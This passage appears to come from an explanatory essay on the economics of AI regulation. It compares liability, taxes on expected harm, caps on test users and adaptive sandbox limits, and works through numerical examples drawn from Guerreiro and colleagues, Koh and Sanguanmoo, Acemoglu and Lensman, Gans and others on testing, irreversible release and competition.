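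The tax also has to be collectable. A developer that earns 10 per user can pay 14 only if it has other money. If it can't pay more than its revenue, it loses all its first-period revenue however many users it has. A larger test costs it nothing more and might show that the system can be sold profitably later, so it releases the system to everyone. Limited liability therefore undermines both kinds of charge in the first period. The tax on expected harm still works in the second period, because a developer that has to give up all its revenue has no reason to keep selling a harmful system.

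### Capping the number of users

Under a cap, the regulator uses its own estimates to work out the best number of users for the test and forbids the developer to exceed it. In the model, the cap is 250,000 users, and every developer would like more, so each supplies exactly 250,000. The regulator doesn't need to know how many more each would like. It also doesn't have to commit in advance to release or withdrawal, because the decision that looks best to it after the test is also the one the policy requires.

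The table compares the policies in the worked example. Its values exclude the developer's own tiny share of the harm and are based on the regulator's belief that the chance of serious harm is 20%.

| Policy | First-period users if the developer believes 20% | First-period users if the developer believes 5% | Value in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | −4,000,000; −4,000,000 |
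| Liability, paid in full | 250,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000; 0 |
| Liability limited to revenue | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0; 0 |
| Tax on expected harm, paid in full | 250,000 | about 353,000 | 500,000; about 482,000 |
| Tax on expected harm, limited to revenue | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0; 0 |
| Cap of 250,000, then approval or withdrawal | 250,000 | 250,000 | 500,000; 500,000 |

The cap does best here because it doesn't depend on what the developer believes or how much it can pay. But a cap only sets an upper limit, so it can't make a developer recruit more people. A developer that is more worried than the regulator, and expects to pay for any harm, might test on fewer people than the regulator wants.

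Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax can have the same effect as the cap if the rate can jump. The regulator could charge nothing if the developer supplied exactly 250,000 people, and take all its revenue, plus whatever it hoped to gain from the information, if it supplied any other number. The regulator could also pay a large enough subsidy for choosing the right number. Their result is therefore about taxes that charge the same amount for each user, which is how economists usually model them. A tax that jumps at 250,000 users is a cap with a financial penalty, and the regulator must do the same calculation to set it.

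A cap also leaves the victims of the test without compensation. In the example, the developer earns 2,500,000 from its test users and keeps it all. This doesn't affect the model's total, which doesn't depend on who gains and who loses, but it would probably matter to the victims. With a tax, the government could return the money to households, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume, or use it to repair some of the damage. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that a tax can help indirectly by raising public revenue, even if it isn't designed to make developers pay for the harm their systems cause.

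### Harms that users overlook

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider users who overlook internal harm because of misinformation, poor self-control or other biases, and so are willing to pay more than the system is worth to them.

Suppose the system in the example is worth 16 to each user before subtracting 6 of internal harm, so the net benefit is still 10. Informed users would pay up to 10, but users who overlook the harm would pay up to 16. A developer with correct beliefs and unlimited funds would expect to pay 14 per user for external harm, so it would make a profit of 2 per user and release the system to everyone. Liability for external harm, which worked perfectly with informed users, therefore fails here. The expected charge would have to rise to 20 per user to cover the internal harm as well.

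Guerreiro and colleagues argue that internal harm drives the developer's interests further from society's than external harm does, because the developer suffers a little of the external harm but none of the internal. In a large population, that difference is tiny, and the loss of informed customers matters more.

The best cap is still 250,000 users, because the regulator bases it on the net benefit of 10, but the cap becomes harder to calculate. If users understand the product, the regulator can estimate the benefit from the price. Here, a price of 16 overstates the benefit by 60%. People might pay a lot for a chatbot because it helps them or because they can't stop using it, and the regulator would need evidence from outside the market to tell which.

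### Whose estimate should decide

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the regulator's beliefs, a convention they take from earlier economic work on disagreement. This makes the cap much more likely to rank first. If the developer is right that the chance of serious harm is 5%, immediate release is worth 3,750,000 and the capped test only about 1,530,000, so the regulator's mistake loses about 2,220,000. If the regulator is right, immediate release is worth only 500,000 less than the test, provided the regulator can fully reverse it.

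With errors this uneven, the regulator should take seriously even a modest chance that the developer is right. If it gave each estimate equal weight, it would put the chance of serious harm at 12.5%, and under the threshold rule it should allow immediate release. The same holds whenever the developer's estimate gets more than about 28% of the weight.

One reply is that the regulator can consider the developer's opinion before applying the rule. If it still thinks the chance is 20%, the cap applies. The regulator also has good reason to discount what the developer says, since the developer profits from being believed. This is a fair defence of the cap, but only if the regulator really listens. The model leaves this step out by assuming that neither side learns anything from the other's disagreement.

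Under liability, the developer's estimate of the risk determines how many people get the system, whereas under a cap the regulator's estimate does. The choice depends largely on who is likely to be right. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. The first is differences in knowledge, and the others are whether those responsible could pay, whether anyone would sue them, and the administrative costs. Guerreiro and colleagues see similar limits to their own policy, saying that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, mostly agree with them and can be held to account afterwards.

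Developers know more than regulators about how their systems work, and often about how people use them. It is less clear that they know more about the harm to strangers, which may never show up in their data. A developer can probably estimate better than a regulator whether a coding assistant will leak passwords. Neither has much of an advantage in estimating the effect of cheap fake videos on an election, and the developer has a financial interest in the answer.

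Regulators may have interests of their own. Economists call it regulatory capture when dominant firms shape rules to suit themselves. Guerreiro and colleagues call it a significant risk but leave it out of their model. Conditional approval gives firms a strong reason to try, because in the example the second-period decision determines whether the developer earns 10,000,000 or nothing. An established company might also welcome strict caps on its rivals. The regulator's freedom to decide afresh after the test is an advantage in the model, but it also gives companies a chance to lobby for a lenient reading of the results.

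But companies can also lobby for low tax rates or legal limits on damages. In a footnote on pollution control in *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman noted that charges set by a government agency may be more flexible than caps set by the legislature, but also more vulnerable to special interests. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to care about who makes the decision and whether outsiders can see the test results, but it doesn't clearly favour charges over caps.

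### When charges do better

Other economists have reached conclusions more favourable to charges. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models two competing technologies, either of which may turn out to be harmful. Scientists choose which one to improve and businesses choose which one to use. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk and learns about harm only when a technology is used. Gans finds that a tax equal to expected harm leads businesses to make the best choices, and that it does the same for scientists under a particular assumption about how research effort produces results.

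Gans then considers less ideal policies, where the regulator can act only against a technology already known to be harmful and liability can't exceed the value the technology creates. Under these limits, liability does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research.

Bans work badly because a harmful technology may still become worth using. Suppose it is worth 10 and does 15 of harm, but further research could make it worth 20. A ban removes the reason to do that research, while a charge of 15 would leave a profit of 5 if the research succeeded. Liability also has an advantage over a tax when people don't yet know whether a rival technology is harmful. A tax on the technology known to be harmful can push too many businesses towards the rival, whereas the threat of liability makes them wary of both.

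This conflicts less with the case for a cap than it appears to. Everyone in Gans's model initially agrees about the risk, and liability also works in Guerreiro and colleagues' model when people agree about the risk and developers can pay. Gans also concentrates on technologies whose expected benefit initially exceeds their expected harm, and Guerreiro and colleagues would release those without a test. He criticises complete bans, not limits on the number of people in a trial. He adds that the case for prohibition is stronger if the harm is so large that even an improved technology wouldn't be worth using.

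Guerreiro and colleagues have moved away from liability. According to Gans, they found in the 2023 version of their theory that unlimited liability was the best policy. In the 2026 version, unlimited liability is best only if developers and regulators also agree about the risk.

The broader argument about charges and limits goes back to 1974, when Weitzman observed that economists had "at least a vague preference" for controlling things through prices. He showed that under complete certainty it makes no difference. The regulator needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, and both lead to the same result. When the regulator is unsure of the firm's costs, the advantage of prices over quantities is roughly

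Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the firm's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is how steeply that cost rises, and B″, which is negative or zero, is how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. Prices are better if Δ is positive. It is negative, making quantities better, if the benefit of one more unit falls faster than its cost rises, because missing the right amount then causes large losses. One of Weitzman's examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight might attract too few, so the government should order the number it needs.

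The formula can be applied to AI by treating keeping a system away from people as the thing produced. Its cost is the value that those people and the developer give up, and its benefit is the harm avoided. If every user does the same amount of harm, B″ is zero and a charge is better than a cap. If harm rises sharply once a system passes a certain number of users, a cap may be better. Weitzman also noticed that prices can have disastrous results in more circumstances than quantities can, so a cautious planner may prefer quantities to avoid "very bad planning mistakes".

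Guerreiro and colleagues assume that every user does the same harm, so they need a different argument for the cap. In Weitzman's model, the firm knows its costs accurately and the planner does not, and a price lets the firm act on that knowledge. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer's opinion of the risk is hidden from the regulator, who thinks it is too optimistic and so sees nothing to gain by letting it affect the decision.

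Weitzman also noted that a simple pass-or-fail check can be much cheaper than continuous measurement, as with pollution seeping from mines. Similarly, a developer can count the users of a model on its own servers far more easily than anyone can add up the harm those users do. He also found that prices gain an advantage when many independent firms have different costs, because the firms that can cut back cheaply cut back more. That advantage would be smaller with a handful of AI developers using similar technology than with hundreds of different factories.

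### Using both

Governments often use liability and prior regulation together. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of medicines, which companies must test before sale and remain liable for afterwards. They study negligence, a form of liability in which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. A court decides how much care was enough only after an accident, when the firm has already chosen its level of care.

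This uncertainty may lead the firm to take too little care, because it might escape paying for an accident, or too much, because extra care makes a finding of negligence less likely. Kolstad and colleagues expect the uncertainty to be greatest for new technologies, where courts have few precedents and scientists know little about the dangers. Their example was genetic engineering, but the description now fits AI at least as well.

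They show that a safety standard set in advance can correct some of these errors. When liability also applies, the standard should be lower than it would be alone, because liability already encourages some care. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also generally favours using both, but for different reasons. Regulators don't know enough about the risks to set perfect rules, and liability is too weak when injurers may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

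A cap on an AI system's release controls how many people use it but not how carefully the developer treats them. Liability would give the developer a reason to monitor for fraud, respond quickly to complaints and block dangerous requests during the test. These precautions might also justify a larger cap. If they reduced the serious harm in the worked example from 50 per user to 45, the best test size would grow from 250,000 people to about 444,000.

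## Setting a limit when the developer learns in private

The cap on test users works partly because everyone sees the result of the test. In practice, a developer sees far more than its regulator. It has usage logs, complaints and its own experiments, and may notice a problem months before anyone outside the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask how a regulator should act when the developer learns in private and the regulator doesn't know what the developer might learn or how fast.

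In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a developer advances it through a series of levels, which can stand for the number of users or the amount of research. Higher levels do more good if the technology is beneficial and more damage if it is harmful. Nobody can go back to a lower level, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawal ends the harm. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the risk, but the developer is more willing to take risks, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm or fears that a rival will overtake it. As the technology advances, the developer learns everything the regulator learns and possibly more.

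The regulator has no probabilities for the different ways in which the developer might learn. It therefore judges each policy by its guaranteed payoff, which is the average result under whichever way of learning turns out worst for society. A policy is robust to learning if no other policy has a higher guarantee. In symbols, the regulator looks for

max over φ of [min over F of E(V)],

where φ is a policy, F is a way for the developer to learn, and E(V) is society's expected payoff at the level where the developer stops.

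### No charge below the limit, no progress beyond it

The main theorem is that a simple policy achieves the best guarantee. The regulator charges the developer nothing for progress up to a certain level and forbids any progress beyond it. The regulator could also charge a fixed fee for taking part, as long as the fee didn't drive the developer away, but it needs to only if it wants the revenue. Such a fee doesn't affect when the developer stops, because it is the same wherever the developer stops. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the policy an adaptive sandbox. It is a sandbox in both senses, because it limits how far a developer can go and lightens the rules below that limit.

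In a made-up example of how the policy works, a developer can widen access to a new system every month for up to a year. At first, everyone thinks there is a 70% chance the system is safe. If it is, each month's expansion brings society a lasting gain of 10 units. If it is harmful, the first month's expansion causes 10 units of harm, the second 20, the third 30 and so on. The developer collects all the gains but bears only half the harm.

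With no further evidence, the regulator expects the second month to be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 and the third to be worth −2. It therefore sets the limit at two months, for an expected total of 5. The developer counts only half the harm and would continue for four months, which would leave society with an expected loss of 2.

The proof that the limit is robust has two steps. First, no policy can guarantee more than 5, because the developer might never learn anything the regulator doesn't know, and in that case no policy can do better than the regulator choosing the level itself. Second, the two-month limit never yields less than 5, because private learning can only improve the result. If the developer reaches the limit, the system is at the level the regulator would have chosen. If the developer stops earlier, it must have had bad news, and news bad enough to stop a developer that ignores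 half the harm would also have stopped the regulator.

This is why the developer should be free to respond to news below the limit. A charge would distort its response, and the regulator can't correct for this because it doesn't know how much of the harm the developer already takes into account. If the developer already counted all of it, a charge of 3 a month would make it stop after one month, although the second month is worth 1 to society. A subsidy that rewards progress may instead lead the developer to keep going after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a legal retrospective by Allen, who found that some financial regulators had come to promote the products in their sandboxes and had helped harmful ones, such as predatory loans, to spread.

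The regulator should enforce the limit regardless of what a developer has learned in private, because it can't distinguish developers who have learned enough to justify going further from those who have become only a little more confident.

### Weak optimism

Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for cases where a developer grows confident enough to continue, but a regulator with the same information would not agree that it should. This arises naturally when harm takes the form of rare disasters, because each month without one is slight evidence of safety.

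Suppose the regulator in the example sets no limit. The developer would stop after four months if it had learned nothing, but it has been watching for an alarming incident that only a harmful system would cause. Because none has happened, its confidence that the system is safe rises to 71% before the fifth month, 75% before the sixth and 86% before the twelfth. Each figure is just high enough for the developer to go on for another month. The regulator would want to be at least 83% sure before the fifth month and 92% sure before the twelfth.

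In this scenario, a safe system runs for the whole year, but a harmful one also has a 39% chance of reaching the twelfth month without an incident. Society's expected loss is 58, compared with 2 if the developer had learned nothing and stopped after four months. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for a wide class of policies without a hard limit, weak optimism is the most damaging way for a developer to learn.

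This result raises doubts about Sam Altman's policy of shipping products to learn from them, because the developer in the example does learn and updates its beliefs correctly. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that weak optimism may explain why some AI scientists warn about the dangers of their work but continue it. Salaries might also explain this, as might the belief that somebody less careful would take their place.

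### What a proportional tax misses

A regulator could instead use a tax to try to stop the developer after two months. In the example, a tax of 3 per month of expansion is about right at the starting estimate of the risk. If the developer learns nothing, it finds the second month worthwhile but not the third.

But the tax stays at 3 however confident the developer becomes. If its confidence rises to 72% before the third month, 80% before the fifth and 90% before the twelfth, it will pay the tax and continue all year. The table gives society's expected payoff under each policy. In the middle column, the news is always just good enough that the developer continues if the policy lets it.

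| Policy | Developer learns nothing | Weak optimism | Developer learns the truth at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit or tax | −2 | −58 | 84 |
| Tax of 3 a month | 5 | about −14.5 | 84 |
| Limit of two months | 5 | 5 | 14 |

The tax is much better than nothing, and its worst result here is tolerable over a single year, but the loss grows for as long as the developer continues. A tax that rose steeply after the second month would do better because it would work much like a limit.

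Koh and Sanguanmoo also give an example in which a proportional tax can fail without any bound. People's consumption grows exponentially with the level of the technology, at rate a, if the technology is beneficial, and shrinks exponentially, at rate b, if it is harmful. Two numbers above 1, γ_P for the regulator and γ_A for the developer, measure how much each dislikes gambling with consumption. For the proportional taxes they consider, the worst-case loss grows without limit as the technology advances if

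(γ_P − 1)/(γ_A − 1) > 1 + a/b.

When a = b and γ_P = 2, the loss is bounded if γ_A = 1.6 but unbounded if γ_A = 1.4. A small difference in attitudes to risk can therefore determine whether the worst case is tolerable or ruinous. The condition doesn't depend on the tax rate.

### Limits that move with the regulator's own evidence

In the full model, the regulator also learns as the technology advances, and it keeps moving the limit to the point where it would itself choose to stop, given what it knows and still expects to learn. Leaving aside the value of future evidence, the regulator in the example would extend the limit from two months to five if it became 85% sure that the system was safe. If its estimate fell to 60% after the first month, it would order the developer to stop at once.

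The regulator changes the limit only in response to its own evidence. A developer that asks for more time may have excellent private reasons, but one that is only slightly optimistic would make the same request. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that asking developers to report what they know does not improve the guarantee.

They also show that the regulator has no reason to go back on the policy later. If the developer stops early, the regulator can infer that stopping is what it would have wanted too, so a developer can't win easier terms by pretending to hesitate. If the developer reaches the limit, the regulator still can't rule out that the developer is only weakly optimistic. Other policies, such as paying the developer to go all the way to the limit, offer the same guarantee but would tempt the regulator to change the terms halfway.

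The regulator's expertise is therefore very valuable. A regulator that never learns anything keeps a safe system at two months permanently. One that could establish at the start whether the system is safe would raise the policy's value in the example from 5 to 84.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think that regulators can get such evidence fairly easily for medicines, because clinical trials routinely produce it. The regulator mainly has to make sure that companies report their trials fully and honestly. Such evidence is harder to get for AI, because nobody is sure what we will learn from the next model about the one after it, and a government may have to pay for its own investigations. *KNOX* (2026) proposes running a developer's confidential model inside protected hardware, so that a regulator could examine it without exposing the company's trade secrets.

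### Why more firms can mean less information

Asking the industry would be cheaper, but Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that competition between firms can leave the regulator knowing less, even though one might expect rivals to expose each other's exaggerations.

In one model, a regulator must decide whether to approve an innovation that could replace an existing product. The firms know how good each version would be, but the regulator doesn't. The best version takes the whole market. If the firm that sells the existing product is the only one developing the innovation, the regulator can take its advice, because the firm profits from the change only if the new product is better.

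When it has rivals, this incumbent recommends approval only if the innovation is an improvement and its own version would win, so it keeps quiet about improvements that would put it out of business. The new entrants have nothing to lose, so each recommends approval whenever it would win the market, even with a harmful product. A regulator that mainly wants to avoid harm therefore listens only to the incumbent.

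If each firm's version has an even chance of beating the existing product, the regulator approves the innovation half the time when the incumbent is the only firm. With two firms it approves 37.5% of the time, and with ten about 10%, even though at least one of the ten versions is almost certainly an improvement. A regulator less worried about harm will approve by default once enough firms compete, but further competition then makes the regulator less likely to find out about a harmful product in time.

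Callander and Li see this pattern in the history of FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told the American communications regulator that FM would interfere with existing stations and with television. The regulator restricted FM heavily, and listeners waited well over a decade for a better technology.

Callander and Li's remedies mostly protect the incumbent. The regulator could promise it a temporary monopoly, so that it gains something from recommending a product that will eventually ruin it. The regulator could also let the incumbent buy the best entrant, but in the model the incumbent pays nothing, which would leave entrants little reason to innovate. Both remedies are large concessions to make for honest advice. The model excludes hard evidence and small-scale trials, so a regulator that can order a beta test is in a better position than the one in the model.

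Good evidence is of little use, however, if the regulator can no longer act on it. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes a race between policymakers learning how to regulate an industry and the industry gaining the political power to stop them. He points to cryptocurrency firms, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections. This is a serious problem for an adaptive limit, which the regulator must be able to tighten as well as loosen. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator would still want to enforce the limit, but not that it could. Callander suggests giving responsibility for regulation to a dedicated agency, partly protected from political pressure, before the industry becomes too powerful.

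### Whether the worst case is too cautious

A regulator that plans for the worst way the developer could learn can give up most of the benefit of a safe system if the developer learns in another way. In the example, if the developer learns the truth at the start, the two-month limit reduces society's expected gain from 84 to 14.

Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that robustness is often a poor guide to policy, but they defend it for risky new technologies. They argue that when the regulator learns quickly, the limit soon moves to roughly the right place and little is lost. When it learns slowly, the possible losses without a limit are so large that even a regulator that assigned probabilities to the different ways of learning, and spread them widely, would want a hard limit somewhere.

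The second part of this reply supports a limit, but not necessarily the one that worst-case reasoning recommends. Suppose the regulator in the example thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer will learn the truth at the start and a 60% chance of weak optimism. Its best limit is three months, worth 10.2, compared with 8.6 for two months and −1.2 for no limit. If it thought the developer was more likely than not to learn the truth, it would do best to set no limit during the year.

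The argument for a strict limit depends on how much harm the system could do. In the cases where Koh and Sanguanmoo find unbounded losses, the possible harm eventually becomes far larger than the possible benefit. That may be true of a system that could help someone start a pandemic. It is much less plausible for a system whose main fault is giving poor advice, so a regulator could reasonably set a looser limit for that system or rely on a tax.

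## The cost of delay and the problem of irreversible release

Whether a delay is justified depends on whether withdrawing the system would end the harm from a mistaken release, and on how anyone would discover that harm.

Economists disagree about how people learn of a new technology's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not it uses the technology. Guerreiro and colleagues rely on limited tests. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harms only through ordinary use. Much of their disagreement about timing follows from these assumptions.

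### What a delay costs and what it saves

Suppose a system has a benefit of 10 per user, as in the earlier worked example, but a lower risk. There is a 90% chance that the external harm is 5 per user and a 10% chance that it is 50. The expected harm is 9.5, so each user adds 0.5 to society's welfare on average. The two periods have equal weight (β = 0.5), and all values below are per member of the population. Suppose also that either a full release or a tiny test reveals the true harm by the end of the first period.

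If the regulator can fully reverse a release, it should release the system at once. Society gains 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the first period. In the second, the regulator keeps the system only if the harm is 5, which adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, for a total of 2.5. Testing first is worth 2.25, or 0.25 less, because of the delay.

If the release is irreversible, society gets the average of 0.5 in both periods, and immediate release is worth 0.5 in total. Testing first is still worth 2.25, which is 1.75 more than immediate release.

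That gain is the saving from the test minus the cost of delay, which is still 0.25. In the 10% of cases where the system is seriously harmful, the test saves society from a net loss of 40 per person in the second period, and this is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2. Economists call this saving the option value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher described it in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, for decisions about developing wild land. A government that builds on a wilderness can't get it back, but if it waits, it can still build later, when it knows more. So even a government that doesn't mind risk should require more than a positive average return before it makes an irreversible choice. In the example, irreversible release has a positive average return but is worth less than a quarter as much as testing first.

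Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. A regulator that did nothing for a period and then released the system would get 0.25, half the value of releasing it irreversibly at once. But testing first would match the value of immediate irreversible release even if the test had only a one-in-eight chance of revealing the true harm and otherwise revealed nothing.

Irreversibility does not always justify a delay either. If the benefit were 20 per user instead of 10, irreversible release would be worth 10.5 and testing first only 6.75, because users would go without that larger benefit for half the system's useful life.

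Most real releases fall between the two extremes. Suppose that some fraction of the use continues after a withdrawal, because people have kept copies or found ways round the ban. In the original example, immediate release is then worth 2.5 minus twice that fraction, so testing first is better if more than an eighth of the use would continue. A regulator that could stop most of the use may therefore still do better to test first.

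Harm can also outlast the system, although Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing the system ends the harm. If someone had already used a model to steal medical records or to persuade a patient to abandon treatment, shutting down every copy would not undo the damage.

### Why setting β to zero gives the wrong answer

Guerreiro and colleagues mention irreversible release only briefly, as the special case of their model in which β is zero and the second period therefore has no weight. The best policy is then to allow any system whose expected benefit is at least its expected harm and to forbid the rest. This policy includes no testing, because the results would arrive only in the second period.

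In the example, this rule allows immediate release, since 10 is more than 9.5, even though a test would be worth four and a half times as much. The rule can also be too strict. If the chance of serious harm were 20%, as in the earlier example, the expected harm would be 14 and the rule would forbid the system permanently. Yet a tiny, fully informative test would be worth 2 per person, because there is an 80% chance it would clear the system.

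Setting β to zero misrepresents an irreversible release, because β measures how much the later period matters, and irreversibility doesn't reduce that. If anything, a lasting mistake makes the later period matter more. Setting β to zero also treats releasing the system and holding it back as equally final, although only release removes the regulator's later choice. A regulator that holds the system back can still decide later whether to release it.

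A better treatment would keep β at 0.5 and require anyone who has the system in the first period to keep it in the second. Testing first then beats immediate release in the example whenever β is more than one-ninth, so the test could take up almost eight-ninths of the system's useful life and still be worthwhile.

The assumption that β = 0 is close to true when a test can't be contained because any tester might copy the model's weights and publish them. Even a small test is then effectively a full release, so the regulator has only one real decision to make. But if the model stays on its developer's servers, a small test is much easier to reverse than a wide release, and this difference makes testing valuable. Guerreiro and colleagues write in their introduction that testing is valuable when deployment is reversible, but in the example it is most valuable when wide deployment is irreversible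 and the test can be reversed.

### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If this happens, every sector that has adopted it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it is clear that they harm learning.

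Let p be the probability that a disaster lies ahead, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if so. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news, and p falls according to

dp/dt = −λp(1 − p).

A sector should adopt the new technology once

extra output now > p × λ × η × L,

where η is the chance that the sector would be unable to switch back, and L is the total value of what it would lose by being stuck.

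In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, p starts at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old and new technologies start out equally productive, the old one improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

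The slow start follows from the model's formula. At first, a sector that adopts has a 0.5% chance per year of being caught in a disaster and unable to leave (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5). Even in the least harmful sector, the damage would cancel out the new technology's entire output, and the old output lost for good is worth 50 years of today's production. The new technology would therefore have to be 25% more productive than the old one to justify the risk, but it starts with no advantage. With growth of 2.6%, the first sector adopts after about 18 years. By then p has fallen from 20% to about 9%, and the new technology is about 11% more productive, which is enough to justify the lower risk. Half the sectors have adopted by about year 35, and the other half follow in roughly eight years.

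In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, the damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities, so a technology that improves faster also becomes more dangerous faster. Second, most of its benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. The second effect is very strong in the 60-year case, because growth of 3.8% nearly cancels the 4% discount rate. The present value of a permanent loss that grows with the technology is then 500 times the first-year loss, compared with about 71 times when growth is 2.6%. The 60-year figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

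In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman consider the case where the damage stays constant as the technology improves. The paradox then disappears, because faster growth speeds up adoption. Adoption is also much quicker in general. They defend their original assumption by arguing that many of the dangers people expect from AI would grow with its abilities. This is convincing for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less so for a student who stops learning to write, since a fairly mediocre chatbot can already do the homework.

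The assumption about learning is harder to accept. In the slower-growth example, nobody uses the new technology for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of a disaster falls by half. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. Researchers can certainly find some misuses that way, but 18 years without use would provide very little evidence about harms that depend on millions of people using a system. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that society might learn something from early adoption in a few sectors, and leave the question to future work.

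Acemoglu and Lensman's model is more useful for deciding which uses to delay. The sectors that would do the most damage to society are not always the ones that would suffer most themselves. Pervasive disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then adopt the technology early. A uniform tax slows adoption in every sector but can't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox" that restricts access by type of use. Sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely, while the most dangerous ones have to wait until a set date. They prove that, in their model, some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation, provided that firms bear less than the full damage.

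### Learning from use

Gans gets a very different result by assuming instead that information comes from people using the system. In his model, if a system is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share of the population using it, so a regulator that keeps the system from everyone learns nothing about whether it is harmful.

The case for speed is stronger when release is reversible. A regulator should then release the system to everyone if it expects the system to do more good than harm, or even slightly more harm than good. In the running example, the average user is expected to do more harm than good once the chance of serious harm passes 11%. But a regulator that can learn only from use, and can reverse the release, should prefer full release to a ban until the chance reaches 20%, because up to that point what it learns is worth more than the expected loss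 in the first period.

The table gives the values in the original example, with a 10% chance of serious harm. The first row assumes that the true harm becomes known by the second period even if nobody uses the system.

| How people discover the harm | Release now, reversible | Release now, irreversible | Hold back or test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time passes | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| A tiny test | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
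| Only wide use | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Immediate release is worth less when it is hard to undo, but delay is worthwhile only if the regulator can learn about the system without wide use. A regulator should therefore hold the system back only when both conditions are met. If wide use is the only way to learn, immediate release is better than delay even when it is irreversible.

In that last case, however, the regulator can do better by releasing the system to only some people. If the chance of noticing harm equals the share of people using the system, the best first step is to release it to about 56% of the population, which is worth about 0.88 per person. This gives the regulator a fair chance of noticing harm early enough to protect the other 44%. Even with a 12% chance of serious harm, when use does slightly more harm than good on average, an irreversible release to about 46% of people would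 be worth about 0.30 per person. Gans concludes that irreversibility makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, but that the need to learn can make a pessimistic regulator more willing to release.

These shares are very large because Gans assumes that the chance of noticing harm rises only in proportion to use. If a test on 1% of the population were almost as informative as one on half of it, the bottom row would look like the middle one. Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore partly a factual one about how much a small test reveals, and the answer will differ from one harm to another.

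Governments can also prepare for harm in advance, which reduces the harm a mistake would do and therefore the need to learn before acting. If better cybersecurity reduced the serious harm in the example from 50 per user to 20, irreversible release would be worth 3.5, more than the 2.25 from testing first. Gans's suggestions include a digital library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people could recognise fakes generated later. He also recommends funding alternative designs of AI before anyone needs them, because by the time a harm appears, the dominant design may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is no longer practical.

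### The case for shipping and learning

Sam Altman's policy, "ship product and learn", is roughly the bottom row of the table. In the 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, he expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and described the long-term risks of very capable systems as "hard to precisely imagine and model". That difficulty is a reasonable argument against relying on tests alone, because a company can't design a test for a harm nobody has thought of. Once a system is released, a few hundred million users will find many uses that the company's staff never considered.

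Delay also has drawbacks. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. The prospect of stricter rules may therefore be enough to discourage people from developing useful products. AI models also become obsolete quickly. If a successor arrives after a year, a six-month test uses up half of the model's useful life (β = 0.5 in the example).

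But learning from a release helps only if someone can act on the lesson. Altman's own short-term examples, cybersecurity and biology, are among the areas where this is hardest. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, its developer can correct the model and users can amend their returns, but shutting down a model that has helped someone spread a dangerous pathogen won't stop the outbreak. The risks that are hard to imagine are no easier to deal with, because nobody knows in advance whether they will be reversible.

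Shipping and learning therefore suits hosted products with visible, fixable faults much better than it suits published weights. It also depends on a government or company being willing to withdraw a product that millions of people rely on.

### When a rival will not wait

A delay costs a developer more when it has competitors, because it may simply hand the market to one of them.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can each release their technology now or run a beta test and decide later. A release shows whether the technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this advantage. Early users supply data that improves the product, and they find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. A laboratory with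 the best model can also use it to build the next one faster.

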